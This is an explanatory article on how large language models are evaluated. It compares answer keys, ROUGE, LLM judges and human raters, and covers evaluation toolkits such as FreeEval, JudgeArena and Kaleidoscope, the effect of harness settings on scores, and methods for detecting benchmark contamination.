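# Unified frameworks for evaluating large language models with benchmarks, LLM judges and human raters

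## Three ways to score a language model, and why they are combined

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers usually evaluate one with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule may use an answer key, an LLM judge or a human rater. An LLM judge is a second language model that scores or compares the first model's outputs, and a human rater is a person who does the same job.

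Evaluators use several scoring methods because people and models can word the same answer in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Ideally, a program would detect whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the best programs for that are the models being tested. Evaluators can restrict the answers so that a simple script can check them, use a metric or a model to grade them, or pay people to do it, but each option has drawbacks.

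### One answer, four scores

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers grade factual answers, includes an example. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."

**Answer key.** If the correct answer is "1813" and the model replies with a full sentence, an exact-match rule marks the reply wrong. A looser rule that searches for "1813" marks it right, but would also accept "certainly not 1813". Benchmark designers often avoid this problem by listing options and asking for a letter. Once the key is written, grading takes almost no effort and always gives the same result. This method works for anything with one checkable answer, such as a number or a program that must pass a set of tests, but not for essays.

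Scoring against an answer key can also measure how well a model handles the question format. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model, on easy school science questions. It scored 72.4% when they checked which answer text the model rated most probable, but 26.5%, about the rate of random guessing, when they listed the options and asked for a letter. The newer Mixtral-8x7B, tested on a harder set of questions, scored higher with the lettered format, at 81.3% compared with 56.7%.

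**Reference-based metric.** Metrics of this type give partial credit for resembling a reference text. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of them for grading summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that turn up in the candidate:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L compares a candidate text with a reference text using their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* words and a candidate of *n* words, recall is R = LCS/*m* and precision is P = LCS/*n*. The usual score combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

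The *Pride and Prejudice* reply has twelve words and shares one with the reference. So R = 1, P = 1/12, and F1 is about 0.15. Studies of hallucination (fluent but false output) commonly treat anything under 0.3 as false, so this correct reply fails. Two more cases from the same study go wrong in other ways:

| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Verdict at 0.3 | Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
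| 1813 | a full sentence ending in 1813 | 0.15 | wrong | right |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | right | wrong |
| Relief (on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0.00 | wrong | right |

An example in Lin's own paper shows that ROUGE can miss differences in meaning. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, since each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with it. ROUGE-L gives the first summary 0.75 and the second 0.5, even though the second reverses who killed whom.

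Still, ROUGE takes little compute, gives exactly repeatable scores, and sometimes agrees closely with human scores on summarization, its original task. But the agreement can vary widely even between similar summarization tasks. Lin compared the average ROUGE scores of summarization systems with scores from people. For ROUGE-L, the correlation was 0.99 on 100-word summaries of single articles from 2002, but only about 0.5 on summaries of multiple articles from 2003.

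**LLM judge.** In *The Illusion of Progress* the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt held the question, the reference, the reply and a few graded examples, and it had to output "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". One of the examples shows a full-sentence reply to a question whose reference is just an actor's name, with the label "correct", so the Austen reply should pass. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general procedure as

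E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where *x* is the material to grade, *C* is the surrounding prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the judge model, and E is the score, label or choice that it generates. The grading standard therefore sits partly in the prompt and partly in the model, and a change to either can move the scores. Each verdict costs a model call, which is more than a string match and far less than a person's time. A judge can grade open-ended text. It can also get facts wrong, and it has biases, such as favouring longer answers.

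**Human rater.** Three people graded the same answers with the same labels. They were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, which is not unusual for a small study. People can grade anything they understand, but they are slow. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries at the scale of the field's yearly competition would take over 3,000 hours. Raters also disagree with each other and make mistakes, and the Austen question shows how this can happen. Austen finished a first draft in 1797, but the novel was published in 1813. A rater who knows this may object to the reference answer, while one who doesn't will accept it, as will most LLM judges that have the reference in their prompt.

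The study compared the automatic scorers with the human consensus on 200 answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. ROUGE and the judge each identified about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of the judge's. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because the sample evidently overrepresented ROUGE's failures. The paper's appendix describes the sample as cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, though that cannot be true of all 200, since two graders that always disagree cannot both identify 96% of the errors.

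The effect on whole-model scores doesn't depend on that sample. On questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 20.2% and Mistral-7B 5.8%, as measured by ROUGE. When the judge scored the same answers, the accuracies were 25.0% and 25.3%, so Llama's large lead disappeared.

### When there is no reference answer

Many requests have no reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that begins with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, which an answer key can score. In the follow-up, the user asks how this affects their daily life and requests three examples. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, repeated itself. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, gave three readable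 examples. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's reply, as nearly any person would.

GPT-4 also described the reply as accurate, but the reply suggests that bond buying may push mortgage rates up, when it normally pushes them down. So in the example that introduces the method, the judge picked the better answer but missed a factual error in it.

In pairwise comparison, a judge model or a person chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt, as GPT-4 did here. In direct scoring, they give one answer a grade or label on its own, such as 7 out of 10. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences more easily, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 1,225 for 50. Direct scoring needs only one grade per answer, though Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

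Evaluators usually report pairwise results as a win rate, the share of a model's comparisons that it wins. The win rate depends on how they treat ties. A model with 55 wins, 15 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 55% over all comparisons and 65% if the ties are dropped.

Zheng and colleagues also give a clear argument for using answer keys and judges together. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations. Its average grade from GPT-4 on open-ended questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The larger LLaMA-13B, without that training, scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 with the judge. The trained 7B model is therefore better by the judge's grades, and the 13B model is better on MMLU. Neither scorer is wrong, because MMLU mostly measures what a model knows and the judge mostly measures how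 well it answers a person.

### How sure a score is

A benchmark result is an estimate from a limited number of questions, whatever the scorer. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, another 100 of the same sort would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true accuracy in 95% of such repetitions. The bootstrap estimates this interval without new questions. It draws 100 results at random from the original 100, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the accuracy of that sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and keeps the middle 95% of the values. Here the interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so another model that scored 74% may be no better.

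This interval covers only the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Biderman and colleagues reproduce two charts of OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One shows a single run and the other shows confidence intervals from ten runs, and they suggest very different conclusions about which models are ahead. Prompt wording also affects scores, and neither chart includes that variation.

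*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to treat evaluations as statistical experiments, but the practice has been slow to spread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. The other 84% may well have reported real differences, but readers can't easily tell.

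### How the methods came together

The first widely used toolkits for evaluating large language models relied mainly on answer keys and other automatic metrics. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021 so that anyone could run many benchmarks on many models with the same code. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, which aimed to judge models on more than accuracy. HELM combined 16 core scenarios, each defined by a task, subject area and language, with seven categories of metric, and measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs.

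In 2023, Zheng and colleagues pointed out that users strongly preferred models with chat training to the base models underneath, yet benchmarks such as MMLU and HELM scored the two almost the same. They introduced two new tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, written by hand, with answers graded by an LLM judge or a person. Chatbot Arena lets the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers, and it gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of votes excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. These figures are dated, since they come from one judge and six models of early 2023, but they led many researchers to accept that an LLM judge could stand in for people.

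From 2024, toolkits such as FreeEval (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began to combine benchmarks, overlap metrics and LLM judges in one pipeline, together with tools for checking the results. This was partly because models were improving faster than people could write new tests or grade open-ended answers. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* (Cao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) notes that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 74% to 95% within two years.

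A framework that combines benchmarks, LLM judges and human raters still needs meta-evaluation, which means testing the evaluation's own data, judges and scores. Combining the methods does not make any of them trustworthy.

The first is whether the test set is sound. Its reference answers may be wrong or debatable, as with the Austen question, and its items may have leaked into a model's training data (contamination). A perfect judge would not help, because it would still give a model credit for memorized answers.

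The second question is whether the evaluators' scores match people's judgments. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, checked this for its judge. Trained annotators rated nine model outputs for each of 200 writing instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then paired the rated outputs and tested whether the judge preferred the one the annotators had rated higher. Giving the judge a high-quality reference text improved agreement more than anything else they tried.

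Such checks do not transfer easily. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), judges' reliability varies a good deal with the dataset, the quality being assessed, the judge model and how people gave their ratings. Small checks can also overstate a judge's reliability. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one of the judge's metrics correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of how well models preserved nuance, but the comparison covered only five models, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

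## How evaluation toolkits are built and what each one covers

An evaluation toolkit is software that loads test data, runs models on it, scores the outputs and records the settings. Many researchers do this with their own short scripts, but separate scripts for the same benchmark can easily give different scores for the same model. A shared toolkit removes much of that difference and saves people from rewriting the code that calls the models each time they add a test or a judge.

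FreeEval, from Yu and colleagues, is a useful one to take apart, because it has parts for nearly every stage of an evaluation.

### One run through FreeEval

FreeEval builds an evaluation out of datasets, steps and a config file. A dataset object loads the test questions and turns them into prompts. Each step does one job, such as marking multiple-choice answers, computing ROUGE, running an LLM judge or checking for contamination. The JSON config file lists the steps in order and holds all their settings, so a user can set up a run without writing code.

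The example in the FreeEval paper scores Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. It then checks whether the model saw those questions in training. These are the settings for the scoring step:

| Setting | Value in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Step type | simple multiple choice | which scoring code runs |
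| Dataset | ARC-Challenge | which questions the model gets |
| Worked examples | 25, from the training questions | how many solved questions come before each test question |
| Seed | a fixed number | which 25 examples the program picks |
| Prompt template | "prompt1" | the wording and layout of the question |
| Model | Llama-2 70B, at a server address | where FreeEval sends the prompts |
| Aggregation | mean | how the single results become one score |

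Each step in FreeEval has three phases. In the preprocess phase, the scoring step loads ARC-Challenge, and the dataset object puts the 25 worked examples before each test question. In the run phase, FreeEval sends these prompts to the model. In the postprocess phase, it works out which option the model chose for each question, averages the results and frees the memory.

The contamination step then goes through the same phases with its own settings. It uses Min-K% Prob, a detector that looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely words in a text. These probabilities tend to be higher if the model was trained on the text. The run ends with an accuracy and a contamination result. The example doesn't correct the accuracy for contamination, so a person has to decide how to interpret the score when the contamination result is suspicious.

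All the steps share a context that stores intermediate results, which would let a judge, for instance, grade answers that an earlier step collected. Steps can also reuse datasets. For example, one step can measure how well a model predicts the text of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and another can have GPT-4 write new questions of the same kind. Comparing the model's results on the two sets is a further test for contamination.

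Model calls account for most of the cost of an evaluation, so FreeEval caches replies to avoid repeating calls. Before it sends a prompt, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the prompt or the model settings change. If the cache already holds a reply under that hash, FreeEval uses it and skips the call. A run can therefore resume after a crash, and someone debugging the scoring code can reuse the same replies. Users can also look through the stored replies in a viewer to see what the model wrote.

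Caching can interfere with measuring how much a model's answers vary. A second request with the same prompt and settings would get the stored reply, so ten runs could return ten copies of the same answer. To get new answers, the user would have to change a setting such as the seed, or clear the cache.

Yu and colleagues also timed FreeEval on a single GPU with Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model. It finished MMLU in 14 minutes, compared with 31 for EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness and 86 for OpenCompass, another open-source toolkit. But when FreeEval sent its requests one at a time, it took 57 minutes, longer than the Harness. Its speed comes from sending many requests at once, which other toolkits can also be set up to do.

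### Why the settings matter

The prompt template looks like the least important line in the config file. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat with two formats and two wordings of each, and got these accuracies:

| Format and wording | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, wording A | 51.1% | 40.7% | 50.1% |
| Cloze, wording B | 47.5% | 38.7% | 50.2% |
| Multiple choice, wording A | 54.2% | 42.7% | 30.6% |
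| Multiple choice, wording B | 54.1% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

As in the earlier comparison with GPT-NeoX-20B, the cloze format uses the probability the model assigns to each answer text, while the multiple-choice format has the model choose a letter. In HellaSwag, the model must pick which of four endings best continues a short description, so guessing gives about 25%. The same model is therefore well above chance in one format and barely above it in the other.

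Multiple choice lowers the model's score by about 20 points on HellaSwag but raises it by 2 to 7 points on the other two tests. Because the direction varies by test, a reader who knows only that one paper used cloze prompts and another didn't cannot adjust for the format. Wording matters less here, changing scores by at most 3.6 points, but that is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

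Newer models handle lettered options much better than Llama 2 did. But the setup has become more important in another way, because many tests now have a model work on a long task over many turns. In these tests, the software around the model, often called a harness, controls which tools the model can use and what information is carried over from one turn to the next.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the choice of harness can matter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its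 own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra almost solves the benchmark at every effort level with the adapter, but its score with the standard harness depends heavily on effort and is lower at low effort than at none. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level. The usual comparison, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, uses each setup's best result and so mixes two effort levels. At high effort, the gap is wider, at 54.8% and 99.9%.

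OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. That seems right, though equal conditions can still favor some models. If a company trains its model to rely on saved reasoning, a harness that discards it will hurt that model more than others. The higher score, from the adapter, is probably more relevant to someone who plans to use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's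 own service.

### What a log can preserve

If settings can change a score by 20 or 40 points, a score is hard to interpret without them. FreeEval uses the config file as the full record of a run. JudgeArena, a toolkit for benchmarks graded by LLM judges, records much more.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) built *JudgeArena* because most benchmarks that use an LLM judge come with their own code and a fixed judge, usually a closed model. JudgeArena runs four of these benchmarks: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and m-Arena-Hard, a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages. The user picks the benchmark, the two models to compare and the judge with a single command. The toolkit loads the prompts and reuses stored answers where it has them or generates new ones. The judge then scores both answers, and the toolkit turns the two scores into a preference between 0 and 1.

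Each run leaves a folder with the settings, a table of every verdict, the overall results and a metadata file. The metadata file includes:

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact command, and all main settings including defaults | whether a default changed between two versions |
| The version of JudgeArena's code and of the software it depends on | whether both runs used the same program |
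| Hashes of the judge's prompts | whether someone changed the judge's instructions |
| A hash of the selection of test prompts | whether both runs covered the same questions |
| Counts of wins, losses, ties and missing verdicts | how the win rate came about |
| Counts of cut-off prompts and answers | whether length limits affected the scores |
| Names and sizes of the output files | whether the run finished |

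The counts let a reader work out how ties and missing verdicts count toward the win rate, which papers often don't explain. In one example file, a model has 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts from 30 comparisons, and a win rate of 0.143. This matches only if each tie counts as half a win and missing verdicts are excluded, since (3 + 1)/28 = 0.143. Counting only wins over all 30 comparisons would give 0.100.

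Recording when a model reaches its length limits also helps readers interpret its scores. Lushtaku and colleagues compared eight open models, and EuroLLM-1.7B came last on every benchmark. It hit its output limit in 24% of its answers, and about 5% of its prompts had to be shortened to fit into the model. It would probably have come last anyway because it is the smallest of the eight, and many of the answers that reached the limit looked degenerate. But without the log, readers wouldn't know that some of the losing answers were cut off.

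However much a toolkit records, some evaluations can't be repeated exactly. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that GPU calculations can differ slightly from run to run, even with the same seed. Hosted closed models are a bigger problem, because the companies that run them can change them without notice or withdraw them. The model name in a log may refer to a different model a month later. OpenAI has been retiring GPT-4o, the original judge for m-Arena-Hard, and once it is gone, nobody will be able to reproduce its verdicts.

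Open-weight models avoid this, since anyone can download the same file and keep it. JudgeArena therefore comes with judge prompts that its developers tuned for open models, and in their tests some of these models agreed with people about as well as closed judges did. But most of the judging in the paper ran through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosted models. Other people can still get the weights, but the researchers didn't control the servers that produced the published verdicts. Similarly, FreeEval's example config gives a model name and a server address but doesn't specify which weights the server holds.

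JudgeArena keeps each benchmark's prompts but uses its own judging method by default, so its scores aren't comparable with those on the benchmarks' public leaderboards. Scores from different versions of JudgeArena may not be comparable either, and logging the setup of each run doesn't fix this. Because users can change the judge, its prompt and its temperature, they can also try many combinations and report the one that makes their model look best. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that a good default and a habit of sharing the metadata file will keep it small, but the file for the reported run doesn't show the runs that someone left out.

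### A workflow for one application

The toolkits described so far mostly compare models on public tests. No public benchmark covers a particular employer's policies, so a team building a chatbot to answer staff questions about leave and pay needs another way to test it. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaleidoscope, a toolkit for such teams from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

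The user describes the application and the people it serves, and uploads the documents it should answer from. A language model then writes test questions for a set of personas, which are invented users, each with a background, a writing style and a reason for using the product. The questions also vary in length, language and difficulty, and some ask for things the documents don't cover, to test whether the application reports that it can't answer. By default, 70% are typical questions that the documents cover, 15% are unusual questions that they also cover, and 15% are questions that they don't cover.

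Kaleidoscope sends the questions to the application, collects the answers, and asks a person to label some of them, by default 20%. The labels depend on a rubric, which defines a criterion, such as accuracy or tone, and the possible grades. For accuracy, Kaleidoscope can split an answer into claims, check each one against the documents, and mark the whole answer inaccurate if any claim is unsupported.

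To speed up labelling, Kaleidoscope shows reviewers a first LLM judge's label and highlights the evidence for it. Reviewers have to choose a label themselves and can't simply approve the judge's, which should make them less likely to accept it without checking. But they still see the judge's label before choosing their own. If it sways them, the human labels will be biased towards the judges' labels, and Kaleidoscope will overestimate the judges' accuracy when it compares the two.

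For each rubric, Kaleidoscope sets up three candidate judges and compares each judge's labels with human labels. It then takes a majority vote among the judges whose macro F1 is above 0.5. If no judge passes, it gives no automatic score and prompts the team to review more answers or fix the rubric.

Each judge grades only one criterion at a time. Tan and colleagues chose this after experiments on 108 answers from four chatbots, which two people labelled on 14 criteria. They write that grading several criteria in one prompt made judges substantially worse, but their detailed results show a smaller effect. They measured agreement between judges and human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With a separate prompt for each criterion, kappa rose from 0.485 to 0.559 for empathy and from 0.337 to 0.376 for verbosity. The best judge model also differed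 between the two setups, at least for empathy, so the separate prompts may not explain all of the improvement.

GovTech tried the workflow for three weeks on a finance claims bot, a human resources bot, a procurement bot and a general staff assistant. Eight testers completed about 12 evaluation runs with about 180 generated test cases, and people reviewed about 40 outputs. Six testers filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and five of them said Kaleidoscope made evaluation more efficient. All six said they took the judges' reliability scores into account.

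GovTech also changed the design in response to the pilot. The first version generated equal numbers of typical and unusual questions, and testers found that too many of the questions looked nothing like real use. Some testers couldn't get the application's documents or wrote only a short description, so GovTech added a web search to fill in the background.

This is decent evidence that people can use Kaleidoscope, but Tan and colleagues didn't test whether its verdicts were correct or compare it with manual evaluation or another toolkit. Most testers stayed with the default judge, so the vote among several judges got little use. Nobody yet knows whether the generated questions would find the faults that real users run into.

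### How demanding the 0.5 gate is

F1 combines precision and recall as it does in ROUGE-L. For the label "inaccurate", precision is the share of the judge's "inaccurate" verdicts that people agree with, and recall is the share of answers people called inaccurate that the judge also labeled inaccurate. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

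Suppose people rate 90 of 100 answers accurate and 10 inaccurate, and a judge labels all 100 accurate. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for "accurate" and 0 for "inaccurate". Its macro F1 is therefore 0.47, and the gate rejects it. When there are two labels and people have used both, the gate always rejects a judge that gives every answer the same label, which is an advantage over checking plain agreement.

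The gate is much weaker against a judge that guesses. If people split evenly between two labels and the judge flips a coin, its precision and recall are both about 0.5 for each label, so its macro F1 is also about 0.5, the same as the threshold. The pilot had about 40 reviewed outputs for four applications, an average of about ten each. With ten labelled answers, five of each kind, a coin-flipping judge passes 38% of the time. Kaleidoscope tries three judges, and if all three flipped coins independently, at least one would pass 76% of the time.

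Labeling more answers hardly helps, because the problem is where the threshold is set. With 100 evenly split answers, the coin-flipping judge still passes about 46% of the time. The gate is harder to pass by guessing when one label is much rarer than the other, or when there are more than two labels. With three equally common labels, for instance, a guessing judge scores about 0.33.

Real judges do better than coin flips, but a judge can pass the gate comfortably and still be poor. Tan and colleagues' best single-criterion judge for verbosity had a precision of 0.756 and a recall of 0.878 for the label "verbose", and an accuracy of 0.736. Those figures imply a macro F1 of about 0.68, well above the gate. They also imply that the judge labelled about half of the answers that people found acceptable as "verbose", so a team that trusted it would spend a lot of time shortening answers that were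 fine.

A threshold of 0.5 is low. It catches obviously useless judges, but with few labels it doesn't reliably catch the less obvious ones. Tan and colleagues don't claim much more for it. They call it a local quality check and encourage teams to set a threshold that suits the risk. A stricter version could require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above the threshold, which would also make teams label enough answers for the check to be meaningful. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be another option. The researchers used it to compare judges in their experiments, but chose macro F1 for the product because they found it easier to interpret.

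No threshold will suit every criterion, because people agree more on some than on others. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.666 on whether an answer was well structured, but only 0.317 on whether it was specific or generic. A strict gate would probably reject every judge on the second criterion, though the fault might lie with the rubric. A gate also requires labelling, and Tan and colleagues expect that teams who test after every small change will get tired of it, skip it and rely on unchecked judges.

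### What each toolkit covers

Other toolkits do part of this work. OpenCompass and Lighteval mainly run standard benchmarks, as the Evaluation Harness does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, created Inspect. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver that produces the answer and a scorer that grades it. The solver can be a single prompt or an agent that uses tools over many turns, so Inspect suits long tasks better than a toolkit built around exam questions. Inspect also keeps detailed logs.

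Other developers can build on it, as Dejl and Pearson (2026) did with *EvalSense* at NHS England, the body that runs England's health service. EvalSense is meant for evaluating models on jobs such as writing clinical notes. It adds a guide that suggests evaluation methods based on the user's answers about the task and its risks, then lists any risks that the chosen methods miss. It can also damage answers on purpose to see whether an evaluator's scores drop.

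GovTech's *MetaEvaluator* is narrower than Kaleidoscope. It runs several LLM judges on a set of outputs, collects human labels through a web page, and calculates how well the judges agree with the human labels. It may be enough for teams that already have test questions and answers.

The table shows what each toolkit offers, according to the sources in the last column. A dash means those sources don't describe the feature, but the toolkit may still have it, or its developers may have added it since.

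| Toolkit | Answer keys or reference metrics | LLM judges | Human labelling | Data checks | New or rewritten questions | Meta-evaluation of judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness | yes | pairwise judges need extra code | – | – | – | – | Yu and colleagues, 2024; Lushtaku and colleagues, 2026 |
| HELM | yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yu and colleagues, 2024 |
| OpenCompass | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | Yu and colleagues, 2024 |
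| Lighteval | yes | MT-Bench; pairwise judges need extra code | – | – | – | – | Lushtaku and colleagues, 2026 |
| Inspect | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | Dejl and Pearson, 2026 |
| FreeEval | yes | yes | yes | contamination | yes | against human labels; bias tests | Yu and colleagues, 2024 |
| EvalSense | yes | yes | can use existing labels | – | – | with altered answers or human labels | Dejl and Pearson, 2026 |
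| JudgeArena | – | yes | uses existing public votes | – | – | against human votes | Lushtaku and colleagues, 2026 |
| MetaEvaluator | – | yes | yes | – | – | against human labels | GovTech |
| Kaleidoscope | – | yes | yes | – | writes new ones from personas | macro F1 gate | Tan and colleagues, 2026 |

The 2024 entries are the most likely to be out of date. For example, HELM's developers have since used LLM judges in some newer leaderboards. When choosing a toolkit, it helps to check its repository for recent releases first, because an unmaintained benchmark runner soon stops working with new models.

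FreeEval is the only toolkit with an entry in every column, but this reflects its range more than its quality. The experiments in its paper cover prompt formats and running times, but don't test whether its contamination and bias checks lead to better conclusions about models. Developers also choose which features to compare. Yu et al. and Lushtaku et al. each published a comparison in which their own toolkit is the only one with a tick in every column.

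Papers also use "meta-evaluation" to mean different things, so two accurate descriptions of FreeEval can seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues list meta-evaluation as a feature of FreeEval, which compares judges with human preferences. Dejl and Pearson write that FreeEval lacks automated meta-evaluation, meaning tests like their own that need no human labels.

The data checks column has the fewest entries. FreeEval's entry covers contamination detection, which finds leaked questions but not errors in the answer key.

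## Checking whether a test set can be trusted

A toolkit gives no warning when it runs a model on leaked questions or grades it against a wrong answer key, so someone has to check the test set separately, ideally before looking at the scores. The main problems to look for are contamination, errors in the answer key or grading code, and questions that no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Contamination is the hardest of these for anyone outside the company that trained the model to establish.

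### Looking for leaked questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Some developers do this for their own models and count a question as contaminated if it shares, for example, a run of 13 words with the training data. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the data. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) looked up the top ten models on a public leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data. Outsiders can still check whether a benchmark came out after a model's stated training cutoff. If it did, it is probably uncontaminated, though *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts this as evidence, not proof.

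Most detectors instead measure how well the model predicts the test text. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. Min-K% Prob, the detector in FreeEval's example run, uses only the least likely tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, defined it as the mean log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens, which tends to be higher for text that the model has seen:

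Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over the E least likely tokens

Here is an invented ten-token sentence, with invented probabilities from two models:

| Token | Marta | baked | 36 | rolls | and | sold | 29 | before | noon | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

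Shi and colleagues got the best results with k = 20, so only two of the ten tokens count. For model A these are "29" and "36", and the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.02)/2 = −4.26. For model B they are "Marta" and "36", and the score is (ln 0.05 + ln 0.20)/2 = −2.30. Model B's score is higher, so it is more likely than model A to have seen the sentence. The user still has to choose a threshold, using texts that they already know a model has or hasn't seen.

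Averaging over all ten tokens and dropping the minus sign gives the model's loss, which is 2.17 for model A and 1.05 for model B. A low loss alone proves little, because some text is easy to predict. The average-loss method therefore compares the loss on the test set with the loss on newly written items of the same kind. Yu and colleagues also built this method into FreeEval. *Skywork* (2023), a report on a Chinese and English model, describes using the method on GSM8K. The developers had GPT-4 write similar problems and computed the losses of 14 models on both sets.

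LLaMA2-13B had a loss of 1.36 on the real GSM8K test questions and 1.33 on the new ones written by GPT-4, so there was no sign of a leak. Aquila2-34B had losses of 0.78 and 1.29, which are hard to explain unless it had seen the test questions or something very close to them. Qwen-14B's losses of 1.03 and 1.14 are less clear, because GPT-4's questions may be slightly harder to predict than the originals. Qwen-14B also had a loss of only 0.42 on GSM8K's official training questions, which developers are allowed to use, and training on them could make the test questions easier to predict too.

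Both methods need the model's probability for every token of a text the user supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies serving closed models reveal few or none of them.

### How reliable the detectors are

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it gives a random seen text a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 in Shi and colleagues' main test, which used Wikipedia articles about events. The seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023, so the detector may have partly picked up the age of the text. Fu and colleagues review later studies that took seen and unseen texts from the same sources, and in those studies Min-K% Prob scored close to guessing.

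Shi and colleagues also planted benchmark questions in the training data of a 7B model. Min-K% Prob scored 0.86 at detecting them, but plain loss scored 0.84, and detection was easy for both because the model learned quickly from a small amount of text. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the Min-K% Prob score on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

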